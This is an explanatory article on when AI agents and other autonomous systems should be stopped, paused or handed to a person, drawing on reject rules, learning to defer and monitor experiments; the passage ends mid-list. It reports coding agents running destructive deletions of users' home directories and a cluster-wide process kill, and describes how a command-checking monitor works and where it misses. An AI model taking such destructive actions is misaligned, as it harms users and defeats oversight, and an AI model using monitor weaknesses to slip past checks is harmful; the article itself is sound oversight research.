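# When Autonomous Systems Should Intervene, Pause or Hand Over Control

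## What counts as an intervention, and how it differs from choosing good actions

Autonomous systems are machines and programs that choose their own actions towards a goal, such as an autopilot holding an altitude or a language model editing files on someone's computer. Whoever builds one has to decide how it picks its actions, and also when something should interrupt those actions by changing them, holding them back or giving a person the controls. Engineers were working on the second decision for undersea vehicles in the 1970s. It now arises daily for AI agents, which can run for hours on real files and accounts with nobody watching each step.

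In December 2025, Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for letting a language model write and run code on a user's machine, ran the command `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. `rm -rf` deletes folders and everything in them without a confirmation prompt. Three of the four targets were ordinary project folders, but the fourth, `~/`, is shorthand for the user's home directory, and the command wiped most of the user's Mac. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI tools, later published the model's own diagnosis.

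Whether a command is good and whether someone should stop it are separate questions, although both are easy to answer for the command above. Suppose instead that the agent wrongly proposes deleting only `tests/`, in a project where version control keeps earlier copies of every file. That is a bad command, but the user can restore the folder in seconds, and a check that halts work over every such mistake may cause more disruption than the mistakes do. Or suppose a user says "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code) and the agent prepares to delete a batch of them from a shared server. The user may want exactly that. Even so, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a separate program for checking the agent's commands, lists this deletion among the things the program should block. The request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have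 meant only the branches on their own machine.

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) describes part of the difference. The designer decides whether a person must approve an action, but whether anyone can undo it depends on the action itself.

### Policy, trigger, false alarm and miss

The word "agent" has no settled meaning, as Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, complain. For comparing a coding tool with an autopilot, a broad sense works best: an *agent* is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses a series of actions towards a goal. Its *policy* is the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, write the policy of a language-model agent as

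*a*ₜ₊₁ ~ π(· | *g*, τₜ)

where *g* is the goal, τₜ is the record of what the agent has observed, reasoned and done up to step *t*, and π is the policy. The "~" means that the agent draws its next action from the probabilities that π assigns.

*Action quality* is how well the chosen actions serve the goal when nothing interferes. An agent can have a sensible aim and still choose a bad action. Docker's *Coding agent horror stories* describes an agent that had mistakenly created a folder named `~` and later tried to remove it with `rm -rf ~`, a command that targets the home directory instead.

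To handle stopping, Duan and colleagues add two more functions. A detector takes the goal and the record and returns 1 if there is an error and 0 if there is none. If the detector returns 1, a response rule returns either "wait" or "intervene". The detector can therefore be right while the response is wrong. A *trigger* is the condition that sets off an intervention. A *false alarm* is an unnecessary intervention, and a *miss* is a needed intervention that did not happen.

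"Needed" is the slippery word. Duan and colleagues collected 1,403 errors by agents working in browsers and desktop applications, and the agents put 725 of them right without outside help. If every error set off an intervention, more than half of the interventions would concern errors that the agents went on to fix alone. (Some repairs took dozens of steps, though, and no amount of further reasoning brings back a deleted home directory.)

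People also disagree about when intervention is needed. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), three trained annotators used the same rubric to mark where an agent's 56-action run called for intervention. Their agreement on location scored 0.047 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One run is weak evidence, and the three would presumably have agreed about a clear case like `~/`. Still, a false-alarm rate based on one person's labels partly reflects that person's judgment.

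Once someone has labelled the actions, the error rates are simple to calculate. Anthropic tested its checking program on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. The program blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions and missed 17% of the overstepping ones. Those misses were only about nine actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. When Anthropic scored the program's first stage alone, which errs on the side of blocking, it missed only 6.6% of the overstepping actions but blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones.

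### Four responses, and who can start them

Four things can happen to a proposed action. The system can *continue* and run the action as proposed. An *override* replaces or alters the action, for instance by removing `~/` from the list or by rejecting the whole command. A *pause* holds the action back until something changes or someone answers. A *handover* passes control, or a single decision, to a person or another system. The last three are interventions, meaning departures from what the system would otherwise have done.

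Real products combine overrides, pauses and handovers. When Claude Code's checking program blocks a command, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route, which makes the block an override. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the model stops and a person decides. If the agent is running in a mode with no way to reach a person, the process ends instead. The "allow this command?" prompt is both a pause and a handover of one decision. Users can be unaware of most of this activity. In Cursor, another coding tool, only about 7% of chats in the mode with an automatic reviewer interrupt the user.

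An agent can start an intervention by stopping to ask, but a person or a separate supervisor can also start one. The supervisor may be a few lines of code or a second model. Anthropic examined millions of interactions for *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), and the agent paused for clarification more often than people interrupted it, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*.

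People may interrupt an agent without having seen a mistake. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) sorts interruptions of web agents into additions to the task, revisions and retractions. In all three cases, the agent may have been choosing good actions for the goal it had before the user changed it, so counting interruptions is a poor way to measure action quality.

### Borderline cases

A definition that depends on what the system "would otherwise have done" requires a way to find that out. For software, one way is to return the system to the same state, switch off the component in question, and see whether the behaviour changes. If the policy involves chance, this test has to be run repeatedly.

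If a car's controller commands ten degrees of steering and a limiter reduces it to eight, this is an override, even if a slight one, because the car would have steered ten degrees without the limiter. Safety filters, which change an action only when it would break a fixed limit, may make many corrections too small for a passenger to feel. If the same limit is built into the controller's own formula, so that it never commands more than eight degrees, the car moves identically but there is no intervention, because no proposed action was changed. Anyone counting interventions must therefore first define which components are part of the agent.

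A warning counts as an intervention only if it changes what the system does. In Claude Code, a main agent can delegate work to a helper. If a checking program finds something suspicious in the helper's history, the main agent still receives the finished work, with a security warning on top. The trigger has fired at that point, but no intervention takes place unless the main agent responds differently, for example by discarding the work. Triggers and interventions are both worth logging, because a trigger that fires often but changes nothing has a different fault from one that never fires.

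A refusal can be either the model's own action or an intervention that overrides it, and the user sees the same message in both cases. When a model's policy selects a refusal to delete `~/`, the refusal is an action that can be good or bad like any other. It is an override when the model has already issued the command and a filter replaces the command with an apology.

An agent that checks its own plan is the hardest case to classify. Some agents have a checking routine with its own trigger, which runs after the agent has proposed an action and can reject it. An engineer can switch that routine off and rerun the case, just as with the steering limiter. It makes more sense to call this an intervention that the system starts on itself, and to keep "policy" for the reasoning that comes before a proposal. Duan and colleagues count only outside help as intervention, and treat built-in retry and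 reflection routines as part of the policy. They also treat an agent's correction of its own mistakes as policy. One agent they studied had to enter a departure airport on Delta's website, but typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar by mistake, recognised the problem a step later and eventually reopened the site. Their definition suits their purpose of deciding when an outsider should step in, but it is too broad for a designer.

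### When asking is an ordinary action

Suppose the policy can also choose to ask a person, who always answers correctly. A correct deletion is worth 1, a wrong one is worth −100, and asking subtracts 0.2 for lost time. If the deletion has a 95% chance of being right, going ahead is worth 0.95 − 5 = −4.05 on average and asking is worth 0.95 − 0.2 = 0.75, so the agent should ask. At 99.9%, deleting is worth 0.899 and asking is worth 0.799, so it should delete. The two options are equal when the chance of error is 1 in 500, which is the loss from asking divided by the loss from a mistake. The agent therefore behaves as if it had a trigger at that threshold, although nobody built one.

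The distinction is hard to draw for any system, because a policy combined with a supervisor is also a policy, a rule that maps situations to actions. Mathematically, there is no need to separate the question of when to intervene from the question of which action to take, and a good enough policy with "ask" among its actions would answer both. Why, then, do designers so often keep a separate trigger?

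One reason engineers build a separate trigger is that they can test it alone. Anthropic could score its checking program on a fixed set of actions, but an engineer testing an "ask" action inside the agent's policy has to run the whole agent, and run it again after each retraining. A separate trigger can also be much simpler than the agent. The first stage of Anthropic's program only answers yes or no, and commands that only read files skip the program. The program receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot argue its way past the check, and detection got worse in trials that added the explanations and the results of earlier commands.

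A coding agent works for its user, but the user does not always control what triggers an intervention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes "hard deny" rules, which an organisation can extend and which apply even when one of its own users asks for the forbidden action.

The separation has drawbacks. With so little input, the program cannot distinguish a job name that the agent looked up from one that it invented. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the program had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. The program is also only partly independent of the agent, because both are Claude models and could miss the same error.

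The deciding factor, at least for destructive actions, is that the calculation above used the probability that the deletion was right, whereas in practice a policy has only the agent's own estimate of that probability. An agent about to delete `~/` by accident presumably has a very high estimate, so it does not ask.

### Good actions with bad interventions, and the reverse

Since the policy and the trigger can fail independently, all four combinations are possible.

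| | Good interventions | Bad interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Good actions | The agent deletes three unwanted folders, and the check lets the command run. | The agent targets the right folders, but the check stops it and the task fails. |
| Bad actions | The agent adds `~/` to the list, and the check blocks the command. | The agent adds `~/` to the list, and nothing stops the command. |

Anthropic reports an internal example in which the system's actions were bad but the intervention was good. In a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (the small units into which a computing cluster divides its work) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs using hundreds of GPUs. The checking program flagged the commands before they ran. Anthropic chose this incident to promote its own product, so it is evidence that such interventions happen, but not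 of how often they do.

A series of file deletions by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is an example of bad actions with nothing to catch them. According to OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, writing in July 2026 and quoted in Willison (2026), the model would try to create a temporary folder by redefining `$HOME`, the setting that holds the home directory's location, and would then delete the real home directory instead. This happened most often when users had given the agent full access, with no sandbox and no automatic review.

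The remaining failure, good actions with bad interventions, is easier to overlook. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) tested mid-task interventions on agents. The interventions consistently lowered the performance of agents that already succeeded often, sometimes mildly and sometimes to the point of collapse.

A final score shows none of this. Suppose three agents each complete 90 tasks out of 100. The first does so with no interventions. The second would complete 60 alone, and interventions help it complete another 30. The third would complete 98 alone, but interventions cause it to fail 8 of those. The third agent needs a better supervisor, or none, and further training of its policy would help little. An evaluator can distinguish the three only by running them with interventions switched off.

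### From levels of automation to levels of autonomy

Much of this vocabulary comes from underwater robotics. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere were controlling remote vehicles and mechanical arms, focusing on supervisory control. In supervisory control, a machine with its own computer acts alone for short periods and in restricted conditions, while a person monitors it and occasionally takes over or reprograms it. The report became famous for its ten-level scale of automation. At the bottom, the person does everything. In the middle, the computer acts if the person approves or, one level up, unless the person vetoes the action in time. At the top, the computer decides, acts and ignores the person. The scale ranks systems largely by who can intervene and hardly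 at all by how well they perform. Critics later objected that a single scale implies that more automation must mean less human control, and in 2000 Sheridan and two colleagues divided automation into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting.

Cars have their own scale, the SAE J3016 levels of driving automation, which *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) cites as proof that such scales can anchor regulation. Scales for AI agents followed in 2025. Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The agent consults an approver only about obstacles it cannot get past and actions with serious consequences, and an observer can only switch the agent off in an emergency. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision,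 separate from capability, so a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every step. Their proposed test fits poorly with this view. It runs the agent alone, adds help until the agent reaches a set score, and assigns the level based on the help required, so an agent that can pass alone gets the top level regardless of how its developers meant it to behave. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, instead rate autonomy by inspecting the agent's code, which comes closer to the designer's decision but leaves out how users and agents interact in practice. Neither approach specifies when an agent should consult its user. Feng and colleagues list that among their open questions, along with how an agent can reliably know when to seek approval.

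## Intervening on predicted failure, and why risk alone does not settle it

The most common way to decide when an agent should consult someone is to set a threshold on risk. A monitor estimates the chance that the system will fail if it carries on, and triggers an intervention when the estimate passes a set number, such as 20%. The estimate can come from the system's stated confidence or from a second model trained on past failures. This rule is provably the best available for one kind of problem, but for others it can fail badly even when the estimate is accurate.

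### Chow's rule

The proof comes from research on machines that read cheques. In the 1950s C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, studied how a machine should recognise numerals in magnetic ink when worn printing or electrical noise made them ambiguous. The machine could read a character or reject it, and a rejected character would go to a second scan or a human inspector. Chow derived the best rule for when to reject a character in 1957 and analysed the rule's error rates in 1970. Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints both papers.

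Let a correct reading cost nothing, an error cost 1, and declining to answer cost *c*. Write *e*(*x*) for the chance that the machine's best reading of character *x* is wrong. Reading the character then costs *e*(*x*) on average, and declining costs *c*. The choice on one character has no effect on the cost of the next, so the machine minimises its total cost by taking the cheaper option every time:

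decline when *e*(*x*) > *c*

At exact equality, the two options tie. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (Soen, 2025) applies the same case-by-case argument to losses of any kind, so the rule is to decline when the expected loss from answering is at least *c*.

Chow's 1970 paper allows a separate cost for each outcome. If *W*c is the cost of a correct reading, *W*r of a rejection and *W*e of an error, the threshold is

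*t* = (*W*r − *W*c) / (*W*e − *W*c)

Suppose a misread cheque costs a bank $50, an inspection costs $1 and a correct reading costs nothing. The machine should then reject any character with more than a 2% chance of error. The same rule applies to the file-deleting agent. If asking costs 0.2 and a mistake costs 100, the agent should ask whenever its chance of error exceeds 1 in 500.

The threshold also determines how many more characters the bank must reject to prevent one more error, and this number rises as the threshold falls. If the bank lowers its threshold slightly from 40%, about four in ten of the newly rejected characters would have been errors. If it lowers the threshold slightly from 2%, only one in fifty would have been, so the inspector checks forty-nine correct readings for every error caught.

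*Multiple Reject Thresholds* (2000), a study of classifiers for remote-sensing images, showed that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. The risk scores therefore need to be calibrated, meaning that about 10% of the cases rated at 10% risk really do fail. If a bank calculates a 2% threshold from its costs but its scores understate the risk by half, it will accept characters it should have rejected.

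Using *c* also assumes that declining carries the same penalty in every case. That is reasonable when the case goes to an inspector who reads almost any numeral correctly in a few seconds, but much less so when it goes to a doctor, a programmer or a stronger AI model taking over a half-finished job.

### When the helper also makes mistakes

Suppose a program that reads medical scans is wrong 30% of the time on some type of case, and the doctor who takes over from it is wrong 35% of the time. If the program hands over every case where its risk of error is above 20%, the doctor gets all of these cases. Over a thousand of them, the hospital gets 350 errors instead of 300 and uses up the doctor's time as well. The threshold can also fail in the other direction. If the program is wrong 15% of the time on another type of case and the doctor only 2%, the program keeps those cases and makes 130 more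 errors per thousand than the doctor would.

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposes *learning to defer*, in which a model may answer or pass the case to a person. The model is trained on the errors of the whole system, including those the person makes after a pass. In the paper's example, a model is poor at detecting melanomas that lack pigment, but the doctor is worse, so the model should answer despite its uncertainty. The paper also proves that ordinary rejection is the special case in which the person's loss is constant. A 20% threshold on the model's predicted risk of error would therefore be exactly right for a doctor who errs on 20% of every type of case and whose time is free.

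The general rule is simple. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed that the system makes fewest errors if it defers whenever the model's chance of being right is no higher than the expert's. They also allow for an extra cost *c*(*x*) of consulting the expert, which gives

defer when *e*model(*x*) ≥ *e*expert(*x*) + *c*(*x*)

For the first type of scan, 0.30 is less than 0.35, so the program should keep the case. For the second, it should defer to the doctor if consulting them is less than 0.13 times as bad as an error.

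The expert may have information that the model lacks, such as the results of further tests. The designer can then estimate the expert's accuracy only as an average over cases with similar model inputs. This average is enough to choose the better option on average, and estimating it requires only a sample of the expert's past decisions on cases with known answers.

Mozannar and Sontag also give an example that complicates the separation between choosing good actions and knowing when to hand over. Their data contain two groups of cases, and the expert is perfect on the larger one. The model can only separate the two possible answers with a straight line. If the designer trains the model alone, the line has to serve both groups and probably separates the answers in neither. If the designer trains it together with the deferral rule, the larger group can go to the expert and the model only has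 to fit the smaller one, which it can do well. The model may well be less accurate on its own, but the model and expert together perform better. The effect should matter most when the model or its training data is limited. A designer who perfects the policy first and adds the trigger afterwards can miss this gain.

### Intervention advantage

A scan needs only one reading, but an agent's run can have hundreds of steps, and a helper that takes over partway inherits whatever state the agent has left. The helper's general accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether to hand over, because the benefit depends on how much the helper can still do from that point.

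Write *h* for the record of the run so far, and *Q*ₐ(*h*) for the expected result of choosing option *a* at that point, with all costs included. The *intervention advantage* is

τ(*h*) = *Q*intervene(*h*) − *Q*continue(*h*)

If continuing and intervening are the only options, the system should intervene when τ is positive. The deferral rule is the one-step version of this, with penalties for errors and for consulting. When success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the average of τ over many runs is the share of runs that intervening changes from failure to success, minus the share it changes from success to failure, minus the penalty for intervening.

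A failure score describes only what happens if the system continues. *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two states with the same risk score of 0.82, only one of which a handover can rescue. Imagine two runs of a coding agent. In run A, the agent keeps editing the wrong file, which a stronger model could easily correct. In run B, the agent has deleted data that the task requires, and the run can succeed only if a backup turns up, which is 18% likely whoever is in control. Suppose success is worth 1, failure −1 and quitting 0, with 0.05 subtracted for a handover.

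| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure if the agent continues | 82% | 82% |
| Chance of success after a handover | 90% | 18% |
| Value of continuing | −0.64 | −0.64 |
| Value of handing over | 0.75 | −0.69 |
| Value of quitting | 0 | 0 |
| Intervention advantage | 1.39 | −0.05 |

The best choice is to hand over run A and quit run B. A threshold below 82% hands over both, and a threshold above 82% hands over neither. Adding a second threshold for quitting does not help, because both runs always fall in the same band. If the two runs are equally common, a controller that can distinguish them averages 0.375 per run, while a rule that uses only the score averages at most 0.03, by handing over both.

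Recalibrating the score cannot fix this, because runs with the same score still have the same score afterwards. If runs scored at 82% actually fail 70% of the time, correcting the scale moves both runs A and B to 70%. Such a correction keeps the runs in the same order, so every threshold on the new scale selects the same runs as some threshold on the old one. Recalibration does help when the threshold was set in advance from the costs, as Chow's rule requires.

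The loss from using a merged score depends on the available options and the penalty for each. Most of the loss in the example comes from failing to quit run B. If quitting were impossible, handing over run B would lose only 0.05 compared with continuing, and a crude threshold would do almost no harm. It would do much more harm if the helper's time were as valuable as a surgeon's, or if taking over could ruin a run that was going well.

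Risk is all a designer needs when the intervention always succeeds. The intervention's value is then the same everywhere, so τ increases with the risk of continuing and Chow's rule is correct again. A program that blocks a command to delete the home directory comes close to this, since the files survive whenever it acts in time.

### Replaying a run and executing every alternative

To measure how much real monitors lose in this way, Zhang and colleagues needed to know the outcome of each option from the same point. Their main tests used ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks in which an agent types commands such as "open" or "heat". The agents were two small language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

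The method, which the researchers call prefix branching, starts with a recorded run. They choose a point in it, replay the agent to that point, and discard the replay if any step differs from the original. From there they carry out each option: the agent continues, an expert takes over, or the run stops. The expert in the main tests was ALFWorld's built-in planner, which works until it finishes the task or reaches the 20-step limit. Each option receives a score for success or failure minus its penalties, on the same scale as the example above, with a further 0.01 subtracted for every step.

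All this happens during development. The finished controller chooses without trying out any options first, using only 26 features of the run so far, such as the step number, the type of the last command, the number of commands available and the agent's stated confidence.

The researchers measured *regret*, the result of the best option minus the result of the option the controller chose. A regret of zero means the controller chose as well as possible, and sending a run to certain failure when quitting was best gives a regret of about 1. In the central comparison, they kept the features, the learning method and the two-threshold decision rule fixed and changed only the label the monitor learned to predict.

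| What the monitor learns to predict | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent will fail if it continues | 0.513 |
| The value of continuing | 0.451 |
| Whether a handover will succeed | 0.124 |
| The intervention advantage | 0.152 |
| The value of handing over | 0.094 |
| The values of both options, with a rule that compares them | 0.069 |

Switching the label from failure to the value of handing over reduced regret by 0.419 (95% interval 0.340 to 0.501), or about four fifths. Chance is unlikely to explain this. The comparison covers 26 training-and-test runs with 84 distinct test tasks. In a second set of tests, at six points spread through each episode, regret similarly fell from 0.295 to 0.098. In that set, the standard failure-triggered system had slightly higher regret (0.286) than always handing over (0.263).

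The intervention advantage did worse as a label than the value of handing over because it compares only continuing with handing over, and here the agent could also quit. A large advantage can mean that the expert will succeed, or merely that continuing would go very badly, in which case quitting may be the right choice. In ALFWorld, a low value for the expert usually also meant that the agent was going to fail, so the expert's value alone indicated much of what was needed about both.

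The failure score predicted failure moderately well, ranking a failed run above a successful one about 74% of the time. Better thresholds gave limited improvement, and regret was still 0.275 even when the researchers chose them using the test results. The problem, as in the two-run example, was that points with similar failure scores could have different best actions. Among points scoring above 0.7, handing over was best at 46% and quitting was best at 48%, and the two kinds were mixed together all along the scale.

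Zhang and colleagues also tested recalibration on the agents' self-reported confidence. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the scores, cut the average gap between stated and actual success rates from 0.463 to 0.006 but left regret unchanged at 0.318. Isotonic regression, a more flexible method that can give different scores the same value, raised regret from 0.358 to 0.462 when they applied it to the failure score.

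These results strongly support the argument, but the test conditions favoured it. The agents were weak and the expert was strong, so continuing was seldom the best option, and at the mid-episode points it was best only 9% of the time. From the better labels, the monitor mostly learned to tell runs that could be rescued from runs that could not. ALFWorld with these agents offers few chances to observe interventions spoiling runs that were going well, which is the main danger with a capable agent.

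The results also depended on the quality of the expert. When the researchers made the expert choose random commands up to 40% of the time, monitors that had learned from intervention outcomes still did better than the failure monitor. When the expert stopped after two or three steps, monitors with a single intervention label did worse than the failure monitor on average. Only the monitor that estimated the values of both intervening and letting the agent continue still improved on it. An expert's low success rate is little help in deciding whether to intervene without an estimate of how well the agent would do alone.

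### The live test

Zhang and colleagues also ran the controllers on 300 new ALFWorld tasks, because replayed runs cannot show how a controller's decisions affect the rest of a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 replaced the built-in planner as the helper. After each step, the controller could continue, hand over permanently, or quit. The best-performing controller estimated the value of each option directly from the features of the run.

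| Policy | Runs handed over | Runs that succeeded | Runs quit | Average net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never intervene | 0% | 24% | 0% | −0.719 |
| Hand over every run | 100% | 40% | 0% | −0.391 |
| Hand over on predicted failure | 48% | 37% | 27% | −0.146 |
| Compare the values of the options | 35% | 45% | 28% | 0.020 |

The value-based controller made 105 handovers, compared with 144 for the failure-triggered one, and completed about 23 more tasks. Its net result was better in all six groups of 50 tasks. It also did better than handing over every run, presumably because the small models solve some tasks that GPT-5.4 fails.

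The controllers look worse in the last column. Quitting every task at the first opportunity would have scored −0.010, better than everything in the table except the value-based controller. That controller's lead over quitting is only 0.030, with no interval to show whether it is reliable. Quitting does this well because the scoring subtracts as much for a failure as it adds for a success. The success rates are easier to interpret, but as the researchers acknowledge, the test cannot separate the benefit of better handovers from the benefit of better stopping. Giving every controller the same fixed number of handovers would be one way to separate them.

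### Where the gain was small

The advantage of the value-based controller over the failure-triggered one shrank a great deal outside ALFWorld.

| Test | Intervention | Reduction in regret | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | Expert takes over | 0.396 | 0.310 to 0.488 |
| ScienceWorld (simulated science tasks) | Three correct steps, then the agent resumes | 0.076 | 0.030 to 0.130 |
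| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Same model answers again with a calculator tool | 0.029 | 0.006 to 0.053 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | Same model answers again with a search tool | 0.019 | −0.020 to 0.061 |

The gain is small on the two reasoning tests, and on HotpotQA it could be zero. Either the second attempt was too weak for its timing to matter, or the failure score already contained most of the information needed for the decision. To find out which, the researchers replaced the second attempt with one that was always correct and retrained the controllers. The gain on GSM8K rose from 0.028 to 0.127, which suggests that the original second attempt was too weak. The gain on HotpotQA rose only from 0.043 to 0.052, which suggests that the failure score already contained most of the needed information.

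As the researchers themselves note, this check provides limited evidence, because the true failure probability is enough to decide whether to intervene. On these tests, a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer loses 0.5, so continuing with failure probability *p* is worth (1 − *p*) − 0.5*p* = 1 − 1.5*p*. A second attempt that always succeeds is worth 0.9 after a penalty of 0.1, so intervening is better whenever *p* is above 1/15. This is Chow's rule. The richer controller has no missing information to supply, so any remaining gain must come from estimating that probability better or using it better.

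Even a good trigger cannot make a useless intervention worthwhile. A small pilot in ALFWorld tested two low-overhead interventions, asking an agent either to reflect and retry or to make a new plan at eight points in its runs. The agent completed the task from at most three of those points, and did better than if it had continued without intervention at no more than one. Every controller trained on these data learned to quit.

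Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their strong results are concentrated in ALFWorld, a simulated household. They have not yet repeated the label-switching comparison with a real helper in place of the planner, or tested software agents, for which the natural intervention might be a restart. The general claim that failure risk can omit what the decision depends on follows from logic, not from these data, but how much the omission worsens decisions in practice is well known only for ALFWorld.

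### When the machine corrects a person

The same quantity applies when a person is acting and a machine might step in. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026) studies this in chess, where a computer can find the best move in almost any position. An assistant that just recommends that move doesn't account for who will play the next one.

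Suppose a club chess player has an even chance of winning from some position. The best move forces a win, but only if a series of precise moves follows, and this player wins only 45% of the time with it. With a simpler move that a grandmaster would reject, the player wins 60% of the time. Replacing the player's move with the best one would therefore hurt the player's chances, while the simpler move would improve them.

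To make this precise, let *V*ᴴ(*s*) be the expected result from position *s* when the person keeps playing as usual, and *Q*ᴴ(*s*, *a*) the expected result when the assistant plays move *a* and the person plays the rest. The benefit of overriding the person is

Δ(*s*, *a*) = *Q*ᴴ(*s*, *a*) − *V*ᴴ(*s*)

This is the intervention advantage when the person continues afterwards. If the assistant may intervene only once in a game, it should do so at the position where the gain is largest, and choose the move with the highest *Q*ᴴ there. A desperate position is often a poor place to intervene, because there may be no single move that changes the outcome much.

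The proof depends on the limit of one intervention, which guarantees that the person really does play the rest. With several, the later moves are partly the assistant's own, and *Q*ᴴ becomes an approximation. (An assistant in a live game also cannot see which positions are still to come, so it has to decide whether to act now or wait.)

Nobody knows a person's true *V*ᴴ, so Narayanan and colleagues trained a neural network on 256 million positions from online games by players of widely varying strength. Given a position and a rating, the network predicts the move a player of that rating would make and how the game would end. They then compared its recommendations with those of Stockfish, a very strong chess program, on 500,000 positions, using simulated players to finish the games. At a rating of 800, roughly beginner level, a single move from the network led to a win more than 2% more often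 than one from Stockfish. At 2400, master strength, the difference was about 0.3%. This makes sense because strong players are better able to follow up the best move.

In simulated games with repeated interventions, the assistant stepped in whenever the predicted gain passed a threshold. The human-based recommendations beat Stockfish's when the assistant made up to half of the moves for 800-rated players, but only up to about 5% for 2400-rated players. Above those rates, Stockfish's assumption that strong play would follow was more accurate, because the assistant was making more of the moves.

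The researchers then recruited 20 players from local chess clubs and had them play 600 games. Detecting a difference of 1% or 2% would have taken tens of thousands of games, so they selected 100 positions in which their model predicted a gain of at least 20% over both Stockfish's move and ordinary human play. Each participant played ten games each from positions after a typical human move, Stockfish's move and the recommended move. These moves had already been made, so participants didn't have to decide whether to accept advice. Below a rating of 2000, the recommended moves won significantly more often than both alternatives. The gap was more than 35% at the lowest level, but at the highest level the recommended moves did no better or worse than Stockfish's.

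The experiment is good evidence that the value of a correction depends on who continues after it. It is weaker evidence about when to intervene, because it tested only positions with large predicted gains and had none with small predicted gains for comparison. The predictions were also unreliable for the strongest players, who showed no gain where the model predicted at least 20%. Some of this may be a selection effect. When strong players gain only 0.3% on average, selecting positions with a predicted gain of 20% will tend to pick out the model's mistakes. A system that intervenes wherever its estimate of Δ is highest has the same problem, so estimates of intervention advantage, like failure scores, need to be checked against real outcomes.

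Chess players outside an experiment can also ignore advice. The formula gives the benefit of a suggested move if the player makes it, so an assistant whose suggestions players follow half the time would need a different calculation.

### Learning the value of actions nobody took

A serious practical objection to this is that a designer can observe whether a run failed, but τ depends on two outcomes, only one of which ever happens. ALFWorld can be rewound to observe the other, but a payment, an email to a customer or a course of treatment cannot. Ordinary logs make the problem worse because the old trigger determined which outcomes they contain. If a company has always handed over runs with a risk score above 70%, it has no record of what happens when such a run continues. On this view, failure prediction is popular for a good reason, because people can measure failure.

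The objection is weak for one-off judgments. A hospital can ask a doctor to read a thousand old scans with known diagnoses and run its program on the same scans. It can then compare both sets of answers without affecting any patient, which is all that learning to defer requires.

Many software agents also work in environments that an engineer can copy and restore, at least during development. Executing a second option from each chosen point increased collection time in ALFWorld by a factor of 2.08, and the trained controller takes 1.4 milliseconds per decision. In a version with four options, Zhang and colleagues kept 92% of the gain by executing only the quarter of the extra branches about which the controller was most uncertain. Executing a random quarter kept 79%. One execution per option was usually enough. When they repeated continuing and handing over five times from 72 ALFWorld points,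 the best option changed at only three of them. It is harder to know whether a controller trained in a copy will work in the original, where users change their minds and servers go down.

When a run can't be rewound to try both options, a company can randomise to estimate the effect of handing over control. It might hand over a random half of the runs whose risk scores fall in some middle range, then compare the results with the other half. Marketers use this approach, called uplift modelling, to find the customers whose behaviour an advertisement changes. It estimates the average benefit for a type of run rather than for a single run, but that is enough for setting a trigger, which also applies to types of run. Randomising is acceptable only when both options are, so a company should not randomise whether to let a destructive command through.

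Past records can also help if the designer is willing to make assumptions. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Tsiourvas and colleagues that uses such records to learn which language model should answer a query. Such methods generally must assume that the records include everything that influenced the original choice, which is doubtful when a person handed over because something "looked off". Another approach, used with the chess network, is to learn from a very large number of ordinary games how people continue from a position, and then simulate the rest. Few fields have 256 million examples, and even with that many, the predictions were wrong for the strongest players.

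The most useful finding from the label comparison may be that a monitor trained only to predict whether a handover would succeed removed most of the regret. That label doesn't require knowing what the agent would have done alone, so any organisation that already hands runs to people or stronger models can record which handovers worked and train a monitor on the results. These records will cover only the kinds of run that the old trigger selected, and for a capable agent they will contain too little information about runs that would have gone well without help. But they would at least let a monitor distinguish runs that a handover can rescue from those already lost.

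## Better actions or more interventions: what direct comparisons show

Deciding whether a supervisor is worth having takes less information than deciding when it should step in. A designer only needs to run the same tasks with interventions off and then on, and count how many results change in each direction. Several research groups did this in 2026. Their counts also help designers decide whether to spend more of their budget on the supervisor or on the agent's own actions.

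### The recovery and disruption condition

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, give the arithmetic. (Theirs is the study, cited earlier by its subtitle, in which mid-task interventions made some successful agents collapse.) Suppose an agent attempts *N* tasks alone, failing *F* and completing *S*. It then attempts them again with a supervisor, and this time completes *C* of the tasks it had failed and fails *B* of the tasks it had completed. Three rates describe the outcome:

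- the failure rate without intervention, *p* = *F*/*N*
- the recovery rate, *r* = *C*/*F*
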